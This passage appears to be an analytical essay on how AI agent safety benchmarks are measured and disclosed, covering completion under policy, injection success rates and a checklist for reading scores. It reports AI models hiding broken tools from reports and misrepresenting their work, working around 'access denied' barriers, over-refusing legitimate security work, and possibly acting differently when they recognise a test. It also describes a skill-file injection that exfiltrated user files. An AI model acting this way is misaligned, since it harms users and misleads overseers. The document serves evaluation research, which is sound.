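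A developer may also use its own model to help build the test. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its evaluation software and analyse results under time pressure, VentureBeat reported in early 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such work, and judged the risk small because it had found no dangerous goals in the model. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on the kind of test the model was used to fix. An outside evaluator with separate software would be a better check.

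### Finishing the job without breaking a rule

ST-WebAgentBench (Levy et al., 2024) tests web agents in business software and measures safety and usefulness in one number. Each of its 222 tasks comes with policies, short rules such as asking for consent before a certain action or staying out of certain records. The policies cover six areas: consent, scope, following instructions exactly, whose instructions take priority, security, and handling errors.

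Completion under policy is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking any of these rules:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \times V_i$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and $V_i$ is 1 if it broke no rule and 0 if it broke any. For the three agents that Levy and colleagues tested, average completion under policy was less than two thirds of the ordinary completion rate. So the agents broke at least one rule in more than a third of the tasks that an ordinary capability test would count as successes.

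The measure doesn't show how often an agent breaks rules. In another invented example, one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 30 of those, while a second completes 55 and breaks a rule in 5. Both score 50%, yet a hospital or a bank would much prefer the second. An agent that gives up also scores zero, as does one that deletes the customer database. Testers should therefore report violations as well, and ST-WebAgentBench has a separate risk ratio for that. Neither the score nor the risk ratio covers rules that nobody wrote down.

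*MobileWorldSafety* reports a similar measure, the share of runs in which the agent did the user's job and resisted the attack. Here too, counting only the runs that reached the attack makes the weaker agents look better. On that basis, GUI-Owl comes first with 50.9% and MAI-UI second with 47.2%. Over all 142 tasks, Qwen3.5 leads with 40.8%, GUI-Owl has 38.0%, and MAI-UI drops to fifth of six with 29.6%. The runs that reached the attack are the right basis for judging resistance to it, but a measure of how much work an agent completes safely should include all the tasks.

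A model that gets better at refusing malicious requests can also refuse more legitimate ones. On security-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. The first result alone would look like progress, but a security team doing legitimate work might disagree.

OpenAI's tests of unsafe execution take a similar approach. The model works in workplace applications for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales, where unclear instructions, lookalike files and complicated permissions can easily cause mistakes. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must get the user's approval. The table gives some of the rates of harmful outcomes.

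| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

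Without the policy, Sol's overall rate is more than five times Astra's. With it, Sol's rate is less than three times Astra's, and this comparison applies to customers because they get the policy by default. The policy barely reduced Astra's leaks of private data, perhaps because an agent won't ask about a disclosure it hasn't detected.

Astra's lower rates probably aren't due to weaker skills, since OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for Sol. But the workplace results don't include how many tasks each model finished or how often it stopped to ask the user. A model that asked before every step would do very well in these results but would constantly interrupt the user.

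### Which risks have tests, and on which devices

Phone safety tests began with MobileSafetyBench, which ran agents in simulated Android phones and looked at misuse and side effects. Chen and colleagues describe it as mostly limited to malicious requests from the user. Two later tests, Hijacking JARVIS and GhostEI-Bench, added attackers who manipulate buttons, notifications and overlays. The table shows which combinations these and the other benchmarks cover. A dash means none of them covers that combination.

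| Risk | Web | Phone | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | SafeArena | MobileSafetyBench; AXIS (replies only) | OS-Harm; Anthropic's computer-use test |
| Deception of the agent | WASP; DECEPTICON; MMA-SafetyBench | MobileWorldSafety; GhostEI-Bench; MMA-SafetyBench | OS-Harm; RiOSWorld; MMA-SafetyBench |
| Unsafe execution | ST-WebAgentBench; RealGUINoise | MobileSafetyBench; RealGUINoise; AnTrap (completion only) | OS-BLIND; OS-Harm; OpenAI's workplace tests |
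| Privacy | AgentDAM; SOPBench | MobileWorldSafety (under attack); GUIGuard-Bench (recognition only) | OpenAI's workplace tests; GUIGuard-Bench (recognition only) |
| Deception by the agent | – | Dong and colleagues' test (single steps, not reports) | – |

All three platforms have many tests of whether the agent can be deceived. Privacy on phones is poorly tested when there is no attacker, because GUIGuard-Bench tests only recognition. The bottom row of the table is almost empty.

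Developers have begun to test honesty, though mostly outside GUI tasks. OpenAI gave models a task that needed web search, with the search tool broken, and counted how often they failed to mention the problem in their final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false claims, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls blocker deception. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's own highlights from that card, including that the newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A test like the one with the broken search tool would be easy to build for a GUI agent, for example with a booking page that never loads.

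#### Conditions that the tests seldom reproduce

The biggest omission may be long tasks. RealGUINoise stops after ten steps, while a skilled person needs a median of 1.6 hours for a task in OSWorld 2.0. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, independently, the chance that it does so at least once is about 3% over 30 steps and 63% over 1,000. But real errors aren't independent. An agent that has misunderstood the job may go wrong at every step, and a careful one may catch its own mistakes. Testers would have to run long tasks to find out which happens more often.

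Real accounts are even harder to imitate. A simulated mailbox might hold twenty messages rather than the ten years of them in a real one. *MobileWorldSafety* uses real Android apps, and some of its tasks involve more than one app, but its web pages are local copies, and it leaves out system settings and other tasks considered unsuitable for risk scenarios. OpenAI gets closer to real work by replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with the new model and flagging misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. The method suits a company that has logs of its own staff's work, but a test on coding tasks can't show how an agent behaves in someone's bank account.

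Hardly any tests cover memory across sessions, although Chen and colleagues' survey *JARVIS or Ultron* lists attacks on memory as one of its sixteen threats. *MobileWorldSafety* partly addresses this by planting text in calendar entries and files that an outsider could have sent earlier, but the agent reads that text and acts on it within a single task. To examine memory, a tester would plant false information in one session, give the agent unrelated work for a week, and then set a task that depends on what it remembers.

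Published results are also rarely broken down by language. In Dong and colleagues' test of reasoning and action, the smallest and largest execution gaps both came from tasks in Chinese apps, but with different agents. Performance in another language therefore can't be guessed from the average, and a firm should run part of any test in the language its staff use.

Some tests, mainly the developers' own, use attackers that learn from failure. Anthropic has tested its browser extension against a program that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. A human attacker might still invent a technique the program doesn't include. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses it for internal injection tests. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks in those tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. A model should do well against the kind of attacker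 it trained with, so this result is weaker evidence than one against an unfamiliar attacker.

#### Agents that recognise a test

Relying on any of these scores means assuming that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work. Models increasingly show signs of evaluation awareness, that is, of recognising or suspecting that someone is testing them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that both new models performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents.

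Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and real work more demanding. This goes further than the evidence, since a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, and the card's results don't show how much of any good score depends on the model noticing the test. His concern is still a reason to trust a perfect score in an artificial setting less. A tester could measure the effect by comparing rates of harm on the same task in an obviously simulated office and in one copied from real work.

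#### Flaws outside the model

Most benchmarks test a model in software that the tester wrote, but customers use the vendor's product. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal files through it. According to VentureBeat, the user connects Cowork to a folder, and an attacker gets a file into it that is disguised as a "skill" document, which holds instructions for the agent. Hidden text in the file directs the agent to upload the user's confidential files to Anthropic's servers through its API. The sandbox blocked unknown addresses but allowed that one, so the upload succeeded.

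The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5. A more resistant model might have ignored the text, but the vulnerability was in the list of approved addresses, which a test of the model alone would not examine. Similarly, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that malicious browser extensions could manipulate trusted agents in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. This weakness is in the surrounding software, so a model's safety score would not reflect it.

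### What the developers disclose

In early 2026 the three largest developers differed widely in what they published about prompt injection, according to VentureBeat's comparison of their model cards. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on each surface, for up to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without breaking them down by surface or repeating the attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and described improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute rates by surface.

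In a restricted coding environment, attackers failed against Opus 4.6 in all 200 attempts. A reader who saw only that result would have missed the model's weakness on the desktop.

OpenAI has since disclosed more. Its card for GPT-6 Astra includes the workplace results above and an injection rate from Gray Swan's benchmark for up to 15 attempts, though its headline figure combines coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic still reports the most about injection. Its November card for the newest Claude models again has a section on injection in agents, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). On accidental harm, OpenAI's table of outcomes is more useful to an office than Anthropic's remark that a model "sometimes" acts recklessly. VentureBeat's comparison predates Google's Gemini 4, so it doesn't describe Google's latest practice. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored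 66.9% on OSWorld 2.0, but that score measures completed work, not safety.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Gray Swan's benchmark, but their figures aren't directly comparable. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra in OpenAI's card and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's July card. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, at 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so either the attacks or the version of the model must have differed. The rate for Opus 5 also rose from 2.0% to 4.8% when Gray Swan enlarged the test. The Claude models are probably more resistant, since attacks succeed less often against them in every version of the test, but the figures aren't precise enough to call them four times as resistant.

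Small differences between scores are even less informative. In the July results, which The Decoder reproduces, Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.8%. These are two versions of one model with different safeguards, so a gap of that size between two companies' models shouldn't influence a purchase.

Tests with similar names can also measure different things, so quoting only one result can mislead. OpenAI ran three tests of whether Astra respects a barrier. After an automatic reviewer had refused an action, Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In the workplace tests with ambiguous tasks, it circumvented restrictions in 0.0% of cases. But when the barrier was a warning from the software, such as "access denied", it looked for another way to do the job in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that these were mostly low-stakes situations and that its other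 safeguards, which were switched off for the test, would have stopped many of the attempts.

OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and data change. The tests also change. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 had separate sections on accidental destruction of data and on asking for confirmation during computer use, while the Astra card covers both in the new workplace tests. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. That is sensible, but it means that readers can't track progress from one card to the next. The safest comparison is between models in the same table, although even there the company chose the test and knows its own model best.

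### A checklist for reading a safety score

- **What exactly did the tester run?** Look for the model, its version, the software around it and the safeguards. If the score is for a bare model, it may not describe the product.
- **What is the denominator?** It could be all tasks, tasks where the agent met the danger, or single attempts. If only one rate appears, ask how many runs failed early.
- **How much useful work did the agent finish?** Look for completion under policy or, failing that, for completion and refusal rates on harmless tasks.
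- **Who decided what was harmful?** If a model did, look for its false alarms and its misses, and how many cases people checked. Be wary if it also powers the agent.
- **Could the attacker learn and try again?** A fixed list of attacks gives a best case.
- **How many different tasks were there?** A thousand attempts on 14 tasks still cover only 14 situations. With no failures in $n$ independent tasks, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$.
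- **Does the test resemble the job?** Check the platform, the language, the length of the tasks and whether the agent had memory and several apps. If the match is poor, run 50 tasks of your own before granting access.
- **What did nobody measure?** The likeliest gaps are private data that leaks without an attacker and false statements in the agent's final report.
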